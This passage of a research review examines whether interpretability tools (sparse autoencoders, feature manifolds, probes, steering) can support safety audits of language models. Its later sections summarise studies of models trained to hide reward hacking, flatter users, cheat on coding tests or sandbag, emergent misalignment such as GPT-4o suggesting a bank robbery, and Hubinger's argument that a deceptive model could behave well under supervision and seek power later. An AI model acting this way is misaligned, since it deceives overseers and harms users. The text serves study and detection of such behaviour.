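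An auditor using a flat list would have no reason to expect an entry for 350 if the sample had skipped it. An auditor who knew the family it belongs to could infer the missing entry. But knowing one family doesn't reveal others that are missing, so an auditor who has found 1,425 manifolds still doesn't know how many the model has.

### Relations that a flat list leaves out

A list can label every feature correctly and still leave out how the features are arranged, which the model may use. Suppose an auditor gives a colleague a perfect list of labels and a record of which features are active on which inputs, and the colleague has to build a replacement activation space from them. If the angles between features only reflect the need to fit in more features than there are dimensions, the colleague can choose any directions that are nearly perpendicular. But if later layers use the original arrangement,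 perhaps to count forward from Monday to Friday, the replacement will fail.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured how closely the arrangement of activations matches the model's behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and gave it similar tasks with months, letters and people's ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at one layer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the averaged output probabilities. When the model answers "Friday", for instance, it gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop.

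Distances along the two curves had correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the same activations had lower correlations, at 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36 respectively. The positions of the ages therefore carry information about the model's outputs that neither separate labels nor straight-line distances would convey.

A defender of flat lists can reply that a dictionary stores each latent's direction as well as its label. The angles between all pairs of directions fix their arrangement up to a rotation or reflection, so a program could recover relations that a person reading the labels would miss. But angles may not be enough to show which latents belong together. In a small test with three known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by angle gave the wrong groups, while grouping them by which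 ones were active together worked well.

Some relations also exist only within a single prompt. In another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, arbitrary words stood for the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, and the prompt listed the words visited on a random walk from square to square. The model's activations came to reflect the grid's layout, and distances along the fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs. These words have no such relation anywhere else, so a list compiled in advance would not contain this grid. An auditor could record that the model can build such maps, but this would describe a procedure rather than add a shape to the list.

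### Three known failures of dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues argue that geometry explains three problems earlier work found with SAEs. If they are right, these problems are an argument against using single directions as the list's entries, but not against listing what a model represents.

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different latents, which leaves an auditor with two lists and no good reason to call either complete. Different latents can still describe the same manifold. One SAE might cover a circle with latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another with latents at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents, but each latent in one set is at least 45 degrees from every latent in the other, so a search for matching latents would find none.

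Instability could also arise without curved features. If each SAE found a random 3% of the model's features, only about 3% of the latents in one dictionary would reappear in the other, even if every feature were a ray. The training algorithm may also cause instability. Bhalla and colleagues cite a redesign, the Archetypal SAE, that addresses it as an algorithmic problem. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether groups of latents from two dictionaries span the same subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues offer the geometric explanation in a short note that doesn't include such a measurement.

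Steering with a single latent also often does little or has erratic effects. For example, the seven days might lie on a circle of radius 1, with a latent pointing from the centre towards Tuesday. Adding this latent to Monday's activation at strength 1 gives a point halfway between the two days in angle, but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. At strength 5, the angle is closer to Tuesday's, but the point is 5.7 times as far from the centre. To stay on the circle, the intervention would have to remove some of Monday while adding Tuesday.

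Curvature can't be the whole explanation. Bhalla and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do. One of these baselines adds the difference between two average activations, which also moves the activation in a straight line, so curvature should affect it too. SAEs may do worse because their training rewards reconstruction and not control, so a latent can detect a property well but have little influence on how the model responds to it.

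The remaining problem is that automated labels can mislead when someone reads a latent alone. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares the latents to the blind men in the old story, who each touch one part of an elephant and draw different conclusions about the animal. In its example of a temperature manifold, a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, and another, for extreme heat, is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but an auditor couldn't learn from either one that the model has a scale running from cold to hot.

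The rhyme labels are harder to explain by geometry alone. A latent that responds to legal parties and to certain rhymes would get a poor label even if each were a simple direction. The labelling method may also favour spelling, since a shared string of letters is easier to spot in a set of examples than a shared sound. In their appendix, Bhalla and colleagues say only that geometry could "partially" explain many known issues with SAEs.

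### Steering along a manifold

An explanation of old failures is more convincing if it also leads to new predictions, which steering can test. Someone who knows that a latent stands for Tuesday can predict that strengthening it will make the model more likely to say "Tuesday". If they know the whole circle, they can predict the output at each step from Monday to Friday.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on their four tasks. For every pair of values, such as Monday and Friday, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the fitted curve, then with each of 50 points along a straight line. They averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved steadily through the values in between, but along the straight line it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, an effect they call teleportation. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control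 Neural Networks* shows that the straight path between two weekdays can also make the model favour words that aren't days.

To put a number on this, they measured how far the steered outputs were from outputs the model gives without steering. The distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* is

*d*(*p*, *q*) = −log Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)

which is zero when they are identical. If the model would normally be certain of "Tuesday" and the steered model gives it a probability of only 25%, the distance is 0.69. They took the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs and accumulated it along the path. Lower totals mean more natural behaviour.

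| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The curve has a consistent advantage, but the comparison is biased in its favour. A straight line from Monday to Friday uses only those two days' average activations, while the curve also passes through the averages for the days in between. An auditor with a flat list of seven days could take short straight steps from each day to the next, which might work almost as well. That auditor would need to know the order of the days, so the result supports recording relations between entries more clearly than it supports using smooth curves.

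Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a test in the opposite direction. They began with a path through the model's normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The result is harder to explain away because the search did not require those activations to lie on the fitted curve. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than straight lines did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the paths for weekdays scored 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. The match for ages was only moderate, at 0.47 against 0.24.

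Sarfati and colleagues found a side effect of straight-line steering that could mislead an auditor. They tried to shift their number-predicting model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the spread at 100. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for 700 produced the right mean but a much larger spread. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. An auditor who used the straight line might conclude that the model's estimate of the mean also controls its uncertainty, when the steering method had caused the larger spread. Steering with interpolated probes kept the spread steady only for means between 300 and 500.

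In all these experiments, the researchers knew the variable and its values beforehand. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) aims to reduce the need for this knowledge by learning the activation manifold from unlabeled data. Its evaluation still uses Wurgaft and colleagues' curve of normal outputs, which they fitted to averages for known answers.

### How far smoothness reduces the cost of checking

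To guarantee anything about a model's behaviour between test points, an auditor needs to know how fast that behaviour changes. The close match between distances along the two curves suggests a way to estimate this. If outputs change at a steady rate along the curve, the auditor can measure the rate and space the tests accordingly. But the match is a correlation between averages, so it may not hold for the worst prompt, which a guarantee has to cover.

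Small changes in probability can also produce large changes in behaviour. Suppose the probability that a model begins its answer with a refusal falls smoothly from 55% to 45%. A system that always picks the most likely word would switch from refusing to complying, and the rest of the answer would follow from that first word. Wurgaft and colleagues measured only the next token, in tasks where the answer was the value they were steering. They list refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the concepts future work should test.

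Developers sometimes want behaviour to change abruptly, as with material withheld from users under 18. An auditor who knows the order of the values can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the model behaves differently at two points, ten tests between them locate a boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance. This search finds only one boundary, so it misses others if the behaviour changes more than once. If a hidden trigger occupied a thousandth of the curve, 32 evenly spaced tests would have only about a 3% chance of hitting it.

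Tests along a manifold also provide little information about activations off it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming that a model's capability declines as its activations move away from the manifold. If that holds generally, activations far from the manifold would tend to make a model incoherent, which is less worrying than competent misbehaviour. However, the assumption concerns the average effect of stronger steering, and an attacker would look for exceptions.

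Even a small step off a curve can matter if the curve bends back towards itself. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Its activations were similar when the car was at the left wall and when it was near the goal on the right, although these positions are far apart on the track. Distances between outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation curve, but only 0.06 with straight-line distances between activations. A small change to the activations in the wrong direction could therefore move the car in the predicted frame from one end of the track to the other, even if the output changes smoothly along the curve.

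A model's activations can also leave a known curve without steering. Sarfati and colleagues abruptly switched the mean of their number series from 300 to 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. An auditor who had tested only the curve of means at a spread of 100 would not have covered the activations in between.

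Adding a second coordinate for the spread would cover them. With 32 values for each coordinate, an auditor would need 64 tests if the two can be tested separately and 1,024 if not. Separate testing looks reasonable in the experiment with the 5 × 5 grid, where steering along one coordinate barely affected the other. For the number series, however, Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the surface of means and spreads by adding the two separate curves, so an auditor would have to list it as one two-dimensional entry and might need all 1,024 tests.

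## The case that audits do not need a complete list

People who hold the third position can accept all the evidence for feature manifolds, for two reasons. One is that an auditor could not tell from a complete list of features whether a model is dangerous, whatever shape the features had. The other is that an auditor may need only a few fragments of a manifold, or no dictionary at all, to find a particular problem.

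### Why a list would not give a verdict

Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* calls enumerative safety "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature is not dangerous in itself. A model with a feature that responds to guns may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. Segerie compares features to atoms, which are a poor guide to the dangers of the molecules they form. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is poisonous, but together they make table salt.

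Segerie worries about properties of the whole model, such as the ability to hack or situational awareness. He expects situational awareness to draw on sub-features like the date, the model's location and its users' current needs. None of these is alarming, and a model without them would be less useful. Understanding the geometry of these features better doesn't help, because an auditor with a perfect map of the circle of days would know how the model represents the day, but not whether it uses that representation to recognise a test.

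Some of what makes a model dangerous may also be absent from its activations when the auditor looks. A system that looks up recipes in a book and follows them needs no feature for any particular recipe. Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be planning anything during an audit, just as a factory-cleaning robot need not have plans for a jungle. The model might behave well because it has concluded that this is a good way to gain influence while supervised, and start planning to seize power only when it has the chance.

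Segerie's evidence is weaker than his arguments. He points out that researchers had already labeled neurons in vision models automatically, and that this had not changed how people make those models more robust. But he acknowledges that the researchers found no simple interpretation for most of the neurons, so their projects never produced the kind of list that enumeration requires.

The first two positions disagree about how to compile the list, but if Segerie is right, even a complete list would not settle the question. He only partly supports the third position, because he also thinks that auditing for deception with interpretability tools is infeasible. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would far more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability tools.

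### What a complete list could rule out

A defender of enumeration can reply that a complete list could rule out some dangerous mechanisms, even if it did not settle whether the model as a whole was safe. For example, a model that behaves well in tests and badly in real use must respond to some difference between the two. If an auditor had a complete list and no feature on it differed between tests and real use, the model could not be responding to such a difference. The auditor would not have to decide whether any feature was dangerous.

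However, test designers and real users write differently and ask about different things, and a capable model will represent many of those differences. The auditor would then have to fall back on Elhage and colleagues' subtler plan. That plan concerns how features combine, so it answers Segerie's point about atoms, but it requires much more than a list.

A feature's absence from the list would be more informative if the model had no ordinary reason to have that feature. Suppose someone trained a model to obey anyone who types a secret passphrase. Nothing else would require the model to recognise that phrase, so a complete list without it would rule out this mechanism. But a dictionary trained on ordinary text could easily miss the passphrase, which would almost never appear there. A complete list would therefore be more useful than Segerie allows, but mostly for features that are especially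 hard to find.

### When a fragment is enough

Even someone who would value a complete list may doubt that audits need one. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, expressed this doubt in an online discussion of SAE research. He had come to see that many people were excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, and he thought they should now revise their hopes. But he had long doubted that exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than "vague, approximate interpretability". He reasoned that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. Wiblin summarised Nanda's view similarly, saying that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

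Whether a partial list is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose a model represents its user's age along a curve, and eight latents cover that curve, each active for a different range of ages. The auditor has labelled only three of them. If users are spread evenly across the eight ranges, each user has a 3 in 8 chance of activating a labelled latent, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten users will. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model estimates ages will almost certainly find out. But if the auditor wants an alarm whenever the user is a child, and none of the three labelled latents covers children's ages, checking more conversations won't help.

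Nanda's percentages have the same consequence. A few uses are enough to reveal a concept that an auditor can detect 90% of the time, but the 10% of concepts that the tools never detect stay hidden however long the auditor watches.

### Models with planted problems

Amodei's account of red and blue teams fits an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. SAE-based methods at first looked like the best available for part of the task, but Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good baseline. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. The teams' success therefore doesn't show that auditors need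 SAEs.

A game with four human teams is too small to compare tools, and the teams cannot replay it once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

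The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool required no access to activations. It used another AI model to write many opening passages, which the model under audit then continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

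SAEs did help in one case, a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in the following numbers of runs:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE labels | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to describe activations in words) | 14 |
| Generated prompts with the start of the answer already written | 15 |
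| Generated passages to continue as plain text | 15 |

The SAE tool gave the agent a filtered selection of labels from 50 general prompts. Some labels concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Rough labels were enough because the agent could check its suspicion by talking to the model. However, the gain may be overstated because Sheshadri and colleagues had used models with this behaviour to tune their tools, including the filter on the SAE labels.

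Another case suggests that a longer list would not always have helped. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results without solving the problem. The SAE labels included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have formed the right hypothesis from that label.

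These results fit Segerie's prediction about ordinary prompting, but they don't show that prompting is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which auditors without access to a model's internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor can narrow the search by looking only at what training has changed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

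They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They ran 44 test prompts through the original model and the retrained ones, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents (about one in 2,100) and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed them. Its change in activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

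The toxic persona latent also became more active before ordinary tests found anything. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. That increase could have been a false alarm. But the latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test too. This result is harder to dismiss because other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight in that model.

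Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit, because they already knew the behaviour, had prompts that produced it and compared models before and after a short period of training. As a partial test of a less informed audit, they ranked the latents using only the training data. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read. But they did not know how to determine which latents caused misbehaviour without a test for that misbehaviour. They propose an "early warning system" and do not claim to have covered everything in the model.

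The result also holds for models other than OpenAI's. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) made similar comparisons in four open-weight models and found that training on misaligned examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

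### Counting safety latents

An auditor could also try to label every relevant latent within a few domains, instead of following one problem. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,758 safety-related latents, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, where several of them work. To find the latents, they used 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and the other was as similar as possible without it. They kept the latents that responded mainly to the query with the concept, and an AI model wrote the labels.

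This resembles a small-scale enumeration, but the number of latents depends heavily on the sparsity budget. Weng and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same part of one layer, each with 20,480 latents:

| Latents active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

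The most accurate SAE had no safety-related latents. None of these counts can be the number of safety features in the layer, since the layer was the same each time. Weng and colleagues prefer a budget of 200 because it gives the most latents and the finest distinctions. That budget is sensible for a targeted audit. The table is a problem for a complete audit, because it gives no reason to think the count should stop at 1,160.

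Weng and colleagues note that their collection leaves out privacy leaks, self-replication and deceptive alignment. Most of their evidence is correlational, although they ran some preliminary steering experiments.

### Probes without a dictionary

If the auditor knows what to look for, a plain probe may be enough. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other collections, some of which used unfamiliar tricks to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful.

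On the unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe on the model's activations scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it was noticeably less accurate than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse on those prompts, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

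A probe only needs to put a flat boundary between two groups, so the probe could have succeeded even if harmful intent is not a single direction. A straight line through the circle of days can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five because they are neighbours, but no straight line can separate Monday and Thursday from the rest. If the values an auditor cares about lie together on a manifold, a probe can pick them out without anyone knowing the manifold's shape.

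SAEs did have one advantage in this project. A latent for question marks showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe might have learned to detect questions instead of harm. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training the probes. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could expose this kind of flaw about as well.

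It is less clear what the comparison means for a complete list. Marks objected that even a perfect, complete decomposition might not produce better probes, so the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs can provide such a decomposition. A comment on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* grants that such results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features. A probe needs labelled examples of the property, which an auditor cannot supply for a danger nobody has thought of. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using probes in targeted audits than against using dictionaries to find unexpected features.

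After this and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team deprioritised fundamental work on SAEs. Its later programme, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advises researchers to start with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when these fail. In a talk about the programme, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could recognise tests, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

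### What a clean result is worth

How much an auditor learns from finding nothing depends on how often the method succeeds. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden problem, and uses a method that finds such problems 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, that probability falls to about 30%. On the type of model in AuditBench that was hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 44%.

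Repeating the audit helps only if the earlier failures were bad luck. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that used activations helped. An auditor would learn little more from sixteen audits with those tools than from one.

The success rates may also be too optimistic for real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops on its own. Like Anthropic's blue teams, the agent knew there was something to find. It also had to make ten guesses for each model, so it could never report that a model seemed fine. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the benchmark also can't measure how often the agent would falsely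 report a problem in an ordinary model.

Targeted audits give up much of the hope of catching "unknown unknowns" that first made listing every feature attractive. Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where the problem is known but no data isolates it, such as telling whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks people believe. But 35% is still a large share to give up, and he suspects that Nanda and a colleague would put it far higher.

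An auditor can also use a fragment to detect a real problem and still be misled about what the model might do. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent, it recommended more illegal actions but did not make more factual errors. Steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. Each retrained model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, which did not match the effect of any single latent. An auditor who found only the toxic persona latent and labelled it "misalignment" would be right that something was wrong, but might not think to check the model's medical advice.

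Weng and colleagues found gaps of this kind in their own collection. When they made a harmful request in Hindi, the relevant latents were weakly active or inactive, and the model failed to refuse. They also asked the model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites and identified three latents that closely tracked its answers. However, the model confidently classed OnlyFans as an adult site even though all three latents were barely active. They suggest that the model may have relied on features they had not observed, or that it only weakly associates the site with explicit content. If it relied on other features, a more complete list could have included them.

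## Whether safety-relevant properties are continuous or multi-dimensional

Feature manifolds matter to an auditor only if models represent the properties an audit looks for as manifolds. If a model represents weekdays on a circle but deceit along a single direction, an auditor can list the direction and ignore the circle. Researchers have shown that models use some curved features. For truthfulness, refusal and emotion, they have mostly shown that one direction is not enough. This is a weaker finding than curvature, because an auditor can still list several separate directions.

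### Circles for days and months

A set of activations can look like a circle even if the model treats its two coordinates as separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that either vary independently or are never active together. For example, features for dog breeds are never active together if each dog has one breed, so each breed can have its own entry in a list of features. A circle is not reducible, because no rotation splits it in either way.

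Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate came to splitting. They found candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and looking at the part of the activations each group reconstructed. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking is better evidence that the test works than that the search can find new manifolds. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features. There may not be many, or most may have more than two dimensions.

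They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right. They moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

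GPT-2 has the same circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday problems right, so a model can have a manifold without being able to calculate with it. Even a model that can do the calculation may not do it on the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months.

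Their best evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. They took the part of the activation that carried the answer to a question about months and inserted it into a plain addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum, such as 14, or sometimes the sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The model does the addition at layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

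The two experiments are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the starting day before the model had added anything. They show that models get the day from the circle. Feucht and colleagues show that the addition then happens elsewhere, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary arithmetic. An auditor could therefore correctly list the circle of months and still be wrong about how the model uses it.

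### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed case, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width, and determine whether the next word fits. In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide and 42 characters have been used. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

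The character count is another case in which a linear probe can succeed without the feature being a single direction. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Yet a linear probe accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. A spiral staircase has the same combination of properties, since you can identify each step by its height alone, although the steps don't lie on a vertical line.

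A straight line would be a poor way for the model to represent these counts. If 150 counts were equally spaced along a ray from the origin, the vector for the last would be 150 times as long as the vector for the first, but the model rescales its activations between layers, which removes differences in length. A straight line would also make comparison hard, because parts of the model called attention heads compare two quantities by taking a dot product, which would grow with each quantity if both lay on straight lines. If they lie on curves instead, a head can rotate one curve so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width, and the dot product then peaks just before the line of text is full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

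Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace substantially impaired the model only when the next token was a line break, and moving the activation to another count within that subspace changed where the model broke the line. Their account also led them to a way to fool the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes, and inserting those characters into ordinary text disrupted the line breaks.

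The dictionary has 10 million latents and was trained with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of the latents cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Two are active for most counts, and combining neighbouring latents closely reproduces all 150 averages. The ten latents and the curve describe the same thing, but using the latents adds what the paper calls a "complexity tax". An auditor working from latents has to follow many connections between counts and widths, whereas the geometric description has a single rotation.

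This study gives some support to each of the first two positions. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so the endless subdivision that worries critics of SAEs did not happen, although some latents did split according to the width of the line. The team also found the latents before the curve, after making little progress with probes and direct interventions, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for. But they could draw the curve only because character count is a known variable that a program can measure. They warn that the method becomes difficult for complex concepts that are hard to describe with numbers. Most of what auditors care about fits that description. In *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, T-Tech's follow-up on open models, SAE latents again responded to particular ranges of positions, but even for counting, automated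 labels often failed to identify what the latents were for.

### Why text produces these shapes

A theory of where manifolds come from could suggest which other features to expect them for. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words appear near each other. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly on which months they are. They prove that simple word-embedding models turn this symmetry into waves. If *x* is the time of year, running from −1 to 1, a month's coordinates are proportional to

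*a*₁ cos(π*x*), *a*₁ sin(π*x*), *a*₂ cos(2π*x*), *a*₂ sin(2π*x*), …

with *a*ₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²))

where σ measures how slowly the association between months fades with distance. The first pair of coordinates draws a circle. The later pairs add ripples, which shrink as *n* grows. If σ is 1, the second pair is 52% as large as the first and the third is 35% as large. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with similar ripples. The predicted shapes closely match those in large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

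The circle of months remained even after every instance of two months appearing together was removed. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and they were enough to put the months in order. On this account, a model can acquire a manifold because of the structure of text, whether or not any task requires it. That would explain why GPT-2 has circles it can't use for calculation.

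Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) explain in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* why distances along such a curve might match distances in the concept. They scale each feature's activations to length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. Suppose two nearby values of the concept, such as two years, are a distance *d* apart, and cos φ is about 1 − *cd*² for some constant *c*. The activations are then about √(2*c*) × *d* apart. The length of each short step along the curve is therefore proportional to the change in the concept, and adding up short steps extends this to paths of any length. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the order along the curve closely matched the true order, with rank correlations of 0.97 and above.

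They also suggest why the curves bend through more dimensions than seem necessary. If a curve is a gentle arc, the next layer's dot products can recover only the value itself. Extra dimensions let the dot products also recover the value's square or cube, or pick out a range in the middle, when the model has to respond to those.

Neither theory covers deception, but together they suggest that curves should appear for concepts whose values have an order that is reflected in which words occur together. Degrees of confidence or severity might qualify, but whether a statement is a lie has no obvious order of this kind.

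### Truthfulness

Among safety-relevant properties, truthfulness has the most evidence about its geometry, and much of that evidence suggests a single direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a growing body of work finding that models encode a simple notion of truth linearly, and that shifting activations along that dimension nudges the models towards truthful completions.

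*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, measured how well a single direction separates true sentences from false ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. It used pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the direction along which the activations in each pair differed most. The scores below give the chance that a random true sentence ranks above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

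| Sentences | Single direction | Probe using all dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from two different collections | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini infers that truth takes up more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts. The first two rows only weakly support this, since the gap between the columns grows from just 0.051 to 0.062. The gap of 0.203 in the last row is much clearer and suggests that the best direction depends on the kind of statement.

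Negation has a larger effect. A truth direction fitted to affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but only 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked the false sentence higher about 92% of the time. A combined direction scored 0.954 on the negated sentences. This agrees with Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), who found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction for truth in general and another for whether the sentence is negated. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds two dimensions, because its "true" and "false" directions are not exact opposites. Directions estimated separately will never be exact opposites, so effective rank is more informative. It was between 1.73 and 1.93, on a scale where 1 means a single axis and 2 means two equally important perpendicular axes.

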